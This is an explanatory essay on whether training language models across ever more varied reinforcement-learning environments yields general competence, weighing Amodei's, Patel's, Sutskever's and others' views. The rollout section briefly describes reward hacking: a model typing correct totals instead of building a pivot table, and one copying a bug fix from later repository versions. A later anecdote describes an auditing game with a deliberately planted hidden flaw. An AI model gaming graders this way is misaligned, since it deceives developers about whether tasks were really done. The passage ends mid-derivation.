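# Scaling the variety of reinforcement-learning environments as a route to general AI competence

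## What a training environment is and what counts as transfer

AI developers train language models partly by practice. They build environments, such as a copied website or a code repository, where a model can act and see what happens. They give the model tasks there and adjust it towards whatever behaviour scored well. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, that Anthropic builds these environments to help its models generalize, not to cover every skill. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had interpreted the same practice as a sign that models lack something people have, since people do not rehearse every piece of software they might one day use.

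### Three stages of training

Practice in environments is the last stage of training. Before that, in pre-training, a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of web text. The resulting base model stores a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to complete tasks.

The next stage is mid-training, a term that *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes has no standard definition. The paper uses it for any phase between pre-training and the final training that mixes more specialized data, such as code, mathematics and instructions, into general text. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, adds written-out reasoning to the mixture, so that the model sees examples of reasoning before it has to solve problems itself. Patel instead uses "mid-training" to mean the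 practice in environments.

Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error stage of training. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program can check success, by running tests or comparing an answer with a known one, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. This stage used to be a small addition at the end of training. By Lambert's figures, it took about 5% as many processor-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026.

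### One spreadsheet task

One example of a training environment is a clone of Excel in which the model must turn a raw dataset into a pivot table (a summary that groups rows and totals them) showing revenue by region. The example comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for an article published by the research group Epoch AI.

When an agent is asked to make a pivot table from a workbook, the environment is the spreadsheet program and everything that determines what an action does there, including menus, cells, files and the way a formula recalculates. The task is the instruction plus a way of judging success. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the environment as where the agent is and what it can do, and the task as what it should do. One environment can therefore have any number of tasks. The grader is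 the program that scores the result, here by comparing the finished sheet with a reference solution. For jobs with no single right answer, such as making a set of slides, the grader may be another language model with a list of criteria.

A language model only reads and writes text (or images), so it needs a harness to connect it to the spreadsheet. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divide the harness into five parts: the standing instructions, the available tools, the format of the results, the rule for how much of the history stays in view, and the procedure the model has to follow. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that a developer can change all of this while the model's weights stay fixed.

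A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. The model reads the instruction, selects the data, opens the pivot-table dialog, puts region in the rows and revenue in the values, perhaps notices and corrects that the program has counted the sales instead of adding them up, and submits. The grader returns 1 or 0. If the grader only compares numbers, the model could also score by typing the right totals into plain cells without making a pivot table. Researchers call this reward hacking. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a coding example in which a model asked to fix a bug looks up later versions of the repository, where someone has already fixed it.

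### What the model learns from eight attempts

A common way to turn scores into changes of weights is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the procedure judges each attempt against the others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule for the "advantage" of attempt $i$, which sets how strongly, and in which direction, the update pushes:

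$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model tries the pivot table eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success lies 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73. Each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (Conventions differ slightly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) divides by the size of the group, as here, while *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

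The procedure then makes every token of the two successful attempts somewhat more likely and every token of the six failures somewhat less likely, and it limits how far one update can go. This is crude because all ten steps of a failed attempt get −0.58, even if nine were sensible and only one was a blunder.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight succeed. In both cases the model learns nothing from the task, although the developer has already paid for the attempts, as *Orchard* (2026), a description of an open system for training agents, points out. *ThinkPrior* calculates that a group of eight contains both outcomes with probability 0.992 when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.337 when it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. The update is also strongest when the model succeeds half the time.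 *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the sum of the advantages' absolute values as $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for $G$ attempts of which a share $p$ succeed. This sum is 6.9 in the pivot-table case and would be 8 with four successes out of eight.

So builders want tasks of medium difficulty, though in practice they accept lower success rates than the formula suggests. *Orchard*'s developers first gave each candidate task eight trial attempts and kept the tasks that the model solved at least once but no more than half the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept a success rate of 2–3%, or a single success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. Accepting such hard tasks makes sense if a developer can run more attempts. At a 2% success rate, eight attempts produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 64 attempts do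 so about 73% of the time. The success rate also rises during training, so a task that is too hard at first may become useful later.

This arithmetic means that this kind of practice mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally. Other algorithms do not need a mixed group, but they also have little to learn from if the model never succeeds. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that mid-training should supply the component skills that reinforcement learning can then combine and amplify. If that is right, we cannot credit the environments alone for a model's success in an unfamiliar setting.

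### From contest mathematics to office software

Mathematics and code came first because a computer can check the results. Barber and Denain date the current wave to OpenAI's o1, which learned from both kinds of problem. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that RLVR became the major new stage of training during 2025. Many mathematics problems hardly need an environment, since the model only has to think and answer.

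Coding tasks need an environment, and those environments have become more elaborate. Early tasks asked for a change that made failing tests pass without breaking the others. Newer ones are closer to a software engineer's daily work, with an issue tracker and a code editor as well as the repository. By the time of Barber and Denain's interviews, builders expected much of the growth to come from office work: filing expense reports, updating customer records, and making slides from a brief, often inside clones of commercial products such as Slack or SAP. They also wanted longer tasks that require the model to work across several browser tabs and applications before submitting anything. As tasks become more complex, the results get harder to check. Even in code, one researcher told them, many solutions pass the tests, but some are much better engineered than others.

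Lambert estimates that a large training run uses around a million environments, but the field has no agreed definition of a single environment. Barber and Denain found that some people use the word for one container (an isolated package of software and files) with one task in it, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. An Excel clone may hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds one, because preparing another repository takes little work. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name, uses the word for an installable software module. Related terms also vary. *ClawLoop* (2026), for example, uses "harness" for the sandbox that most others would call the environment.

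Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, complain that "environment scaling" is used for three different activities: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks for the same setting, and building new settings. They propose reserving the term for the last. They define an environment as a set of executable rules that determine the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Goals and starting conditions belong to the task. A thousand bug fixes in a thousand repositories, all reached through the same command line, are a thousand environments if one counts containers, but under this definition they are arguably one environment with a thousand starting conditions. A developer could therefore greatly increase its environment count while adding very little of the variety that Zhang and colleagues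 care about.

### Four distances

"It generalizes" can mean that a model coped with a slightly different spreadsheet or that it coped with a different line of work. It helps to separate four cases:

- A new task in a known environment. The model practised pivot tables in the Excel clone and now has to draw a chart there.
- A new environment in a known domain. The model has to make the same pivot table in another company's spreadsheet program, where the menus and formulas work differently.
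- A new domain. After practice on spreadsheets, the model has to repair a code repository or play a game.
- A known environment under a new harness. The clone and the pivot table are the same, but the model used to issue text commands and now has to click on screenshots.

These are not evenly spaced in difficulty, and they have no fixed order. For a model that has only made pivot tables, writing a macro in the familiar clone may well be harder than making a pivot table in a rival program.

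It is also not obvious when an environment counts as new. Zhang and colleagues propose letting an agent probe two environments in any way it likes for a fixed number of steps, then comparing the records of its actions, observations and feedback. If no way of probing produces a difference, the two environments are the same for the agent, however different their code. This test is useful for catching environments that differ only in their code, but it is easy to pass. For a model that works from screenshots, a new colour scheme would be enough to make an environment count as new.

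The harness needs its own entry because changing it can sharply reduce performance even when the job stays the same. *Orchard* reports that one coding model, OpenSWE-32B, completed 62.4% of repairs under its own harness but 3.6% under an unfamiliar one, although *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that training under one harness brought modest gains under two others. The boundary between harness and environment is partly a matter of choice. Bai and colleagues assign the tools and the form of observations to the harness, while Zhang and colleagues make both part of the environment, so renaming every tool creates a new harness under the first definition and a new environment under the second. A more practical rule is that only the harness has changed if the spreadsheet would still respond to the same underlying operation in the same way.

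Experiments often change two of these things at once. *Orchard* tested its models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that go well beyond repository repair, using a harness that was also new to the models. A low score could come from either the new tasks or the new harness.

### Transfer, coverage and speed

Suppose a model makes a flawless pivot table in a spreadsheet program that its developer never built an environment for. This may be transfer, meaning that practice on other tasks caused the improvement. It may also be coverage, meaning that the training data already included the same task or a very similar one. Pre-training text contains many pivot-table tutorials. Developers also reuse successful rollouts as mid-training examples, as Barber and Denain report, so the training data can include a task even if the reinforcement-learning stage never does.

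To show transfer, an experimenter must test the model in a held-out environment, one kept entirely out of training, and compare the result with the same model's score before training. A high score alone is not enough, because the model might have scored as well without the training. Coverage is still useful, since a customer who wants pivot tables will not care whether the skill came from direct training or transfer. But coverage gives no reason to expect competence in a program the model hasn't trained on, which is what Amodei and Patel disagree about.

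They also need to agree on what to measure. Most tests record success at the first attempt, but Luo and colleagues describe positive transfer as faster mastery of a second task after learning a first. The two measures can rank models differently. For example, one model might score 40% in an unfamiliar accounting program and never improve, while another starts at zero and reaches 90% after ten tries. Most employers would prefer the second model, even though the first scores higher on a first-attempt test.

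In an interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. The second student is more sample-efficient, meaning she needs less experience to reach a given level. Amodei concedes that models are far less sample-efficient than people, since they train on trillions of tokens and nobody reads trillions of words, but he adds that a trained model adapts very well to material within a long prompt.

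In-context learning is the ability to pick up a new task from information in the prompt or the episode, without any change to the model's weights. What the model learns this way is lost when the episode ends unless something records it. Continual learning would make the improvement last, so a model used at a company would get better at that company's work from month to month. Meta-learning is learning how to learn. A model trained on enough different programs might become better at figuring out new ones, as well as skilled at those it trained on. Long rollouts make it harder to separate first-attempt success from speed of learning, because a model that spends its first two hundred steps opening every menu and testing every button has learned the program within its first attempt.

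## The case that varied environments will produce general competence

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is repeating the history of text prediction. By his account in a February 2026 interview with Patel, early language models learned from narrow collections of text. OpenAI's GPT-1 trained on literary writing, which he remembers as fan fiction, perhaps a billion words of it. Getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds of text. For GPT-2, OpenAI (where Amodei then worked) collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model trained on this wider mixture began to do things nobody had set out to teach it. Given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression.

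On this account, reinforcement learning is partway through the same change. Developers started with contest mathematics, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task, so Amodei expects models to generalize more as the variety of tasks grows. In his view, an Excel environment is like a single web page in pre-training, which developers include to help the model generalize, not so that it can recite the page.

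The argument rests on a view he set out earlier in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He wrote that clever methods matter little and that progress depends on a few ingredients: raw compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. Predicting the next token is one scalable objective, and reaching a goal for a reward is another. He therefore calls it a red herring to treat reinforcement learning as a special case.

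### Evolution and sample efficiency

Amodei calls the models' poor sample efficiency a puzzle, but guesses that it won't matter. A language model starts as random numbers, without the structure that evolution gives a newborn's brain. Training therefore has to substitute for some of evolution as well as some of a lifetime's learning, so comparing it with a childhood alone makes the model look worse than it is. He places in-context learning somewhere between people's long-term and short-term learning, and points out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million-token prompt.

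If Amodei is right, the huge amount of training a model needs is no more evidence against its ability to learn than the length of evolutionary history is evidence against a child's. The relevant test is how quickly the finished model learns something new. People learned to use spreadsheets without evolving further, so if a model needs more changes to its weights for every new kind of software, the analogy fails on the point Amodei's argument depends on. Patel pressed him on roughly this point, asking why companies teach models to use Slack if a fast in-context learner exists or is about to. Amodei replied with his remark about building environments for generalization, and said he could speak only for Anthropic.

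Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, suggested another explanation in Patel's interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), that models may be too small. He compared a model with 2 trillion parameters to a brain with 30 to 300 trillion synapses, 15 to 150 times as many, though he said he did not know how to convert parameters into synapses. Larger models learn from fewer examples. They also share more of their internal machinery between languages, while smaller models keep separate neurons for each. Bricken also thinks we overestimate human learning, since someone opening Photoshop for the first time would probably watch a demonstration. Unlike Amodei's explanation, his implies that a bigger model should learn faster in an unfamiliar program even if its developer adds no new environments.

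### Why variety might teach a model to learn

A model that always practises in one spreadsheet program can succeed by memorizing where the pivot-table command is. If it practises in a thousand programs with the command in different places, searching for the command becomes the better strategy. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that when the available actions, their effects and the feedback change from one environment to the next, old habits stop working and the agent has to infer the new rules by interacting. More attempts, or more tasks under the same rules, would not create the same need to infer rules.

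Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes what such training might look like in Patel's August 2026 interview, *Ryan Greenblatt*. His view is useful because he does not work for an AI developer. He imagines a huge number of environments in which the model must work out what is going on, learn fast from feedback and manage limited resources, and in which a mistake can leave it much worse off. A model trained this way could start work at the chipmaker TSMC, which never appeared in its environments, and learn the engineering job there.

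Greenblatt sees an early form of this in how models read unfamiliar code. He guesses that a current model can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet perhaps reached the understanding a person has after a day. These are impressions, and developers train models most heavily on code, so the example is weak evidence of how well this ability would transfer to chipmaking.

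Greenblatt's second argument is about current models. He bets that a random sample of the environments used to train Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would look very different from what people actually use the model for. If so, its usefulness already depends on transfer, helped by a small amount of more realistic training. He also finds it hard to name any kind of intellectual work, including work that is difficult to grade, on which models did not improve a good deal between GPT-4 and Mythos. We would expect such broad improvement if transfer were strong, but also if pre-training had improved everything at once, and his comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

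Patel wasn't convinced, and said that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt answered that the graduate would do a pretty good job after some time to practise and talk to people, because most fields are shallow enough for a quick generalist to learn. They disagree about how far skill at quickly learning work whose results can be checked carries over to persuading a president or running Google, which Patel called an empirical question.

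Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also treats fast learning as the goal. On a 2026 podcast, summarized in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, he said that the GPT models were originally exciting because they could learn in context, and that one purpose of reinforcement learning is to make models better at it. When the interviewer suggested that reinforcement learning seemed to improve one thing at a time, Pachocki pointed to how much compute OpenAI is buying.

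He also gave a reason why practice on checkable problems might help elsewhere. When a mathematics problem takes a year, it is hard to check what the solver should do on the first day, even though the final answer may be easy to check. A model that learns to judge its own partial progress has learned a skill that medicine and law also require. This seems plausible to me only for long tasks, because a five-minute problem with a known answer gives little practice in judging unfinished work.

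### Ten thousand years of tasks

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate how much practice this would take. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for coding agents. They start from GPT-3, which could handle many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, often better than models that developers had tuned for each task. They think reinforcement learning is still at the stage before GPT-3, with narrow practice and brittle results, and that training across thousands of diverse environments will move it past that stage.

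The arithmetic starts from DeepSeek R1, which trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need 50,000 hours to do them all, or about six years of working around the clock. The authors put the compute for this stage at about 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 10¹⁸ per problem across all attempts. A run on the scale of a frontier model's pre-training would use about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many. If the compute per problem stays the same, the developer would need a thousand times as much material, which would take a person 50 million hours, or about 6,000 years. The authors take 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude.

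The result depends heavily on how often the model attempts each problem. Twice as many attempts would halve the number of problems needed, and the authors say they have little evidence about whether future training will use more attempts or fewer. They compare the total with the work that went into *Grand Theft Auto V* or Windows Server 2008, around 10,000 years each. But they convert their own total from hours to years as if work continued around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year, fifty million hours is 25,000 years, so if the software figures count ordinary working years, the environments would have to contain considerably more work than either product.

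A bigger difficulty is that this estimates how many tasks a developer needs to use up a given amount of compute. Another 600 million mathematics problems would meet that number and add almost no variety. The calculation also doesn't explain why broad competence should appear after 6,000 years of tasks rather than 600 or 600,000. For that, Barnett and colleagues rely on the comparison with GPT-3, whose training text would have taken a person tens of thousands of years to write.

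We can also begin to test their forecast on models from late 2026, since it concerns what happens once developers have thousands of environments and comparable compute. Reinforcement learning for Beam already took more processor time than pre-training. If a large run uses about a million environments, as Lambert estimates, each would need to contain about 50 hours of human work to supply 50 million hours of tasks. We don't know whether they do, or how many of them differ in more than their files.

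### Replication training

Pre-training was easy to broaden because people had already written the text. Barnett and colleagues ask readers to imagine having to write the whole training corpus by hand, which is roughly the position of a company building environments. They propose using software, which people have also already made in great quantities.

In replication training, the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The grader can run the original and the copy on the same inputs and compare the results. A simple first target would be a command-line tool for an obscure hashing algorithm, which turns any file into a short string of characters. A small error in the copy usually produces a completely different string, so it is easy to detect. Later targets could include websites, professional software and games.

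Proponents choose this kind of task because it should reward a model for reading long instructions closely, noticing its own earlier mistakes, and persisting through work that might take a person months without settling for a result that only looks finished. They admit that thorough tests are still hard to write, and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of anything, except when moving software to a new system or rewriting an old one.

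It is less clear that replication provides the right kind of variety. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, a model that copies ten thousand programs through the same editor and command line is working in more or less one environment. It might become a superb programmer and still be unable to do the work of an accounting department. Proponents of replication training partly agree. They doubt that it alone will automate all work, and call it a possible bridge to whatever comes next.

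They also have a commercial interest, since their essay ends by advertising for engineers to build environments. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. In September, the Chinese portal Sina reported that Google had completed the deal (新浪网, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026). According to the Chinese news site Phoenix, Patel is one of Mechanize's investors (凤凰网, *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年*, 2026), so he is doubting a thesis that he stood to profit from.

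### An agent that nobody trained for the job

Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, gave the same account of language models in the May 2025 interview with Patel. When models were the size of GPT-2, tuning them for particular tasks gave much better results on those tasks. By GPT-4, one broadly trained model did better than the smaller specialists. Douglas expected reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern as developers used more compute for it, and said the change would be "extremely obvious soon".

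His best example was a game Anthropic had played internally. One team gave a model a hidden flaw by training it to believe that AI systems have a long list of bad habits and to act accordingly, for instance by recommending chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Other teams had three days to find the flaw, and one did it in 90 minutes. Bricken then gave Claude his team's tools for looking inside models. Claude questioned the flawed model, noticed the odd preference for chocolate, tested it with an invented request about tomato soup, and found the flaw without help. The job combines programming, scientific reasoning and some insight into how another mind might work, and Douglas said Anthropic had never used reinforcement learning to train Claude for it.

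This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because probably little training material resembles the game. But the ingredients were familiar, and Bricken supplied the right tools. Neither man said how the same model would have done before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the environments contributed.

A more modest example is backtracking, when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Barber and Denain's Epoch AI article quotes Karpathy's observation that models spontaneously develop such reasoning-like strategies when they train on a wide range of checkable tasks. Backtracking could help with almost any kind of problem. Bricken cited it as a good sign but added that it was not generalizing very well at the time.

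Patel raised a deeper doubt, that reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. He cited research from Tsinghua University in which a base model, given enough tries, solved as many problems as a model trained with reinforcement learning. Douglas answered that the experiments probably used little compute compared with pre-training, and that Google DeepMind's Go and chess systems had learned to play beyond human level from reward alone. I think this is a good answer to the claim that reinforcement learning *cannot* create new skill, but it gives little support to the idea that the skill will be general, because those systems learned games with fixed rules.

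Patel asked whether a model would be able to do his taxes by the end of 2026. Douglas said it would if someone at a laboratory cared enough to do some reinforcement learning on interpreting the tax code. Patel asked whether that meant models still wouldn't be able to do things without specific training. Bricken had said earlier that he thought a model could do taxes without it, but Douglas's answer sounds much more like coverage than like the transition Douglas had predicted.

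Both men also argued that even if progress in algorithms stopped and models never generalized well, office salaries are so large that it would be profitable to collect data on each job and train models on it directly. That may be true, but this approach would automate office work without requiring skills to transfer between jobs. A model that could do most office work in 2030 would therefore not be enough to show that Amodei was right about generalization.

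### Three claims that travel together

Discussions of scaling environment variety tend to conflate three claims. The first is that training on more environments improves results in held-out environments. The second is that, past some scale, the improvement extends to kinds of work far from anything in training. The third and most ambitious is that developers can reach general competence with the methods they already have.

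| | More environments help in held-out ones | The gains become broad | Existing methods are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Expects this as the range of tasks widens | Perhaps; confident only that they go most of the way |
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with about 10,000 years of tasks | Doubtful for all human work |
| Douglas | Yes, with early signs in 2025 | Yes, as compute grows | Yes for office work, given the right data |
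| Greenblatt | Yes | Yes, but unevenly across fields | Leaves room for other mechanisms |
| Pachocki | Implied by his support for scaling | Expects progress in fields that are hard to grade | Expects to need more ideas as well as scale |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, if the rules really differ | Yes, across different rules | No; they also want agents with learned rules for updating themselves |

Almost everyone here accepts that more environments help, but hardly anyone states flatly that existing methods are enough. Amodei comes closest among the heads of laboratories. He thinks pre-training, reinforcement learning and in-context learning may together produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he told Patel that he did not know for sure. Anthropic is working on continual learning anyway, and he gave that work a good chance of success within a year or two.

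Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't. He still has some doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He worries that models might master every checkable task and apply many of those skills elsewhere, but still be unable to do some tasks that can't be checked. In that case, adding environments would have helped throughout but only partly succeeded in producing general competence.

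### What would count as the same thing happening again

The pre-training analogy carries so much of this argument that it is worth asking what researchers measured the first time. Amodei recalls that they checked how well GPT-1 predicted many kinds of text outside its training collection. The standard measure for this is the loss, the average surprise at each next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

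Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, 10% adds 2.3 and 50% adds 0.7, so the loss falls long before the model's best guess is right. Any piece of writing, such as a contract or a recipe, can serve as a test without anyone building a grader.

GPT-2 is less clear evidence for the value of breadth than the story suggests, because it was also much larger than GPT-1 and trained on much more text. Amodei lists size and quantity as ingredients too, so they should also have helped. Training on the web may also have improved predictions of other text partly because the web contained similar text. The house-price example is more impressive, because the model had to find a relation between numbers in its prompt, but a web scrape contains plenty of tables, so the model may have trained on similar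 examples.

Reinforcement learning has no measure of progress quite like the pretraining loss. Success rates on spreadsheet tasks and in games are not directly comparable, and every new test requires an environment, a grader and a harness. Pass-or-fail scores also hide early progress. A model that improves from one success in a million attempts to one in ten thousand succeeds a hundred times as often, but a test with a hundred attempts will almost certainly show zero successes both times.

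When Patel remarked that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law, Amodei replied that other companies had published results on mathematics contests in which scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Each doubling of training time therefore added about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks. This is good evidence that more training keeps improving performance, but it relates performance on a kind of task to the amount of training on that kind of task. Testing the analogy would require measuring how performance in *unfamiliar* environments changes with the number of different environments in training, with the model and the total compute held fixed. If Amodei is right, that performance should rise as the number of training environments grows, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar environments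 should shrink.

Douglas was impressed that GPT-4 beat smaller models tuned for a single task. His version of the analogy suggests a simpler comparison that needs no common unit. Researchers would train a smaller model extensively in one accounting program, then test it there against a larger model that had practised in thousands of other environments but never used that program. A win for the larger model would resemble the results that persuaded people about text, although a sceptic could fairly object that it may have learned accounting from manuals in its training text rather than from the other environments.

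## The case that building environments one by one reveals a failure to generalize

Patel accepts that models are improving, but he is puzzled by people who expect human-level AI soon and also think that building practice versions of Excel and web browsers is a good way to get there. In the December 2025 essay, he argues that these two beliefs undermine each other. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he expects one within a decade or two.

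### Patel's dilemma

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI developers spend heavily on training particular skills into models before release, such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel.
2. Either models will soon learn such skills on the job, directing their own learning as people do, or they won't.
3. If they will, training the skills in advance is pointless.
4. If they won't, AGI is not near, because most jobs depend on things a worker can only learn on the job.
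5. So anyone who expects AGI soon should regard most of this training as wasted effort.

Patel supports premise 4 with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model for the task would be easy to train. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes the biologist valuable. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so a developer would need a separate training pipeline for those slides and for each of the laboratory's other small tasks. A person learns each task from a colleague's explanation and a little practice. Patel reckons that a worker does a hundred things a day that depend on such local knowledge, and that these tasks change from day to day.

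He sees the same problem in robotics. People learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware can already do useful work. A system that learned as well as a person would therefore solve much of robotics. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand homes to collect examples of people picking up dishes and folding laundry.

Patel disputes the common reply that office skills matter little because developers only need to automate AI research, after which a million copies of an "automated Ilya" (Sutskever) can work out how to learn efficiently. He finds it very implausible that a researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also notes that laboratories pay to teach models skills such as a consultant's use of PowerPoint, which automating Sutskever would not require. He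 infers that the laboratories expect models to keep generalizing poorly and are therefore building in whichever skills they hope to sell.

Patel also thinks that enthusiasts base their confidence on pre-training, where the returns to scale were almost as regular as a physical law. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to produce a gain like the one between two generations of GPT. Ord inferred this from OpenAI's benchmark charts for its early reasoning models. The estimate is discouraging about compute, but it doesn't cover what would happen if a developer spent the same compute on far more varied environments.

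### Sutskever on why people learn faster

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He found it hard to reconcile this behavior with models' high scores on difficult tests.

Sutskever offered two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or the trouble may come from how people choose the environments. In pre-training, developers use all the text they can get, so they don't have to think much about which text to include. They do have to choose which environments to build, and Sutskever has heard that every company has teams making new ones. A team that wants impressive scores on release day will naturally ask what training would help on the benchmarks, and may end up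 building environments that resemble them without fully intending to.

As Sutskever notes, this would explain the gap between test scores and usefulness only if models also generalize poorly. If practice on benchmark-like problems carried over to ordinary work, the source of the problems wouldn't matter much. His account is a reason to distrust rising benchmark scores as evidence of transfer, since a new environment may closely resemble the test. But a developer could fix that by choosing environments differently. Patel raised this option and contrasted it with finding a method that learns from one environment and improves at something else. Sutskever thinks finding such a method is the fundamental problem.

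Sutskever illustrates this with the two students discussed earlier, one with 10,000 hours of practice at competitive programming and the other with 100. He thinks models are an extreme version of the first student, because developers gather every contest problem ever set and then generate variations. After that much preparation, it should not be surprising if the skill doesn't extend beyond contests. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before her 100 hours. Sutskever answered that she simply has "it", a quality he remembered in a fellow undergraduate.

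The comparison helps show why a contest score can mislead, but both students practised a single subject. Amodei and Barnett are proposing something more like a student who also practises for 10,000 hours but spends ten hours on each of a thousand subjects. We can't tell from Sutskever's example how quickly she would learn a new subject.

Sutskever's argument about evolution is more of a challenge to the optimists. Amodei had defended models' need for so much data by saying that training must provide some of what evolution gives people. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because her eyes already work so well. Sutskever thinks he could recognize cars well enough to drive when he was five, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have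 prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them reliably. This suggests to him that people have "better machine learning, period", not just better inherited knowledge.

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) adds that the genome is too small to hold a pre-trained brain. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights fill terabytes. (At two bits for each of its three billion letters, the genome would be under one gigabyte, which helps his case.) Evolution also doesn't explain why a model needs so much data for each new skill *after* pre-training, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

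Still, Patel suggests that evolution produced this better learning method by finding good settings and objectives for the brain's learning, and left most of the content to be learned within a lifetime. If so, a slow and extremely wasteful process across many generations and habitats produced a fast learner. Greenblatt hopes that training in varied environments can do something similar. Human skill at mathematics is good evidence that a much better learner is possible, but it doesn't show whether training on many environments could produce one at an affordable cost.

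Sutskever believes machine learning is missing some principle but says he can't discuss his many opinions about it publicly, so outsiders can't judge his alternative. He also allows that human neurons may compute more than researchers assume, which would make people harder to match. His company, SSI, had raised $3 billion by then and was prioritizing research over scale, so he has a stake in this too.

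### Whether larger models would close the gap

Bricken suggested that models need so much data because they are small. Patel accepts that larger models need fewer examples to learn, but argues that the gap between models and humans is too wide for size to close. A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Training a model on 20 trillion tokens uses 100,000 times as much data, and training one on 200 trillion uses a million times as much.

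The calculation uses a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper for a language model's loss, the measure of prediction error described earlier:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to many training runs. Since compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, one percent more parameters costs one percent of the data. At the best split of a fixed budget, the two changes must cancel out, so

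$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now make the model infinitely large. The parameter term disappears, and the developer can cut the data until the data term has grown by the same amount. The loss stays the same while the data shrinks by a factor of

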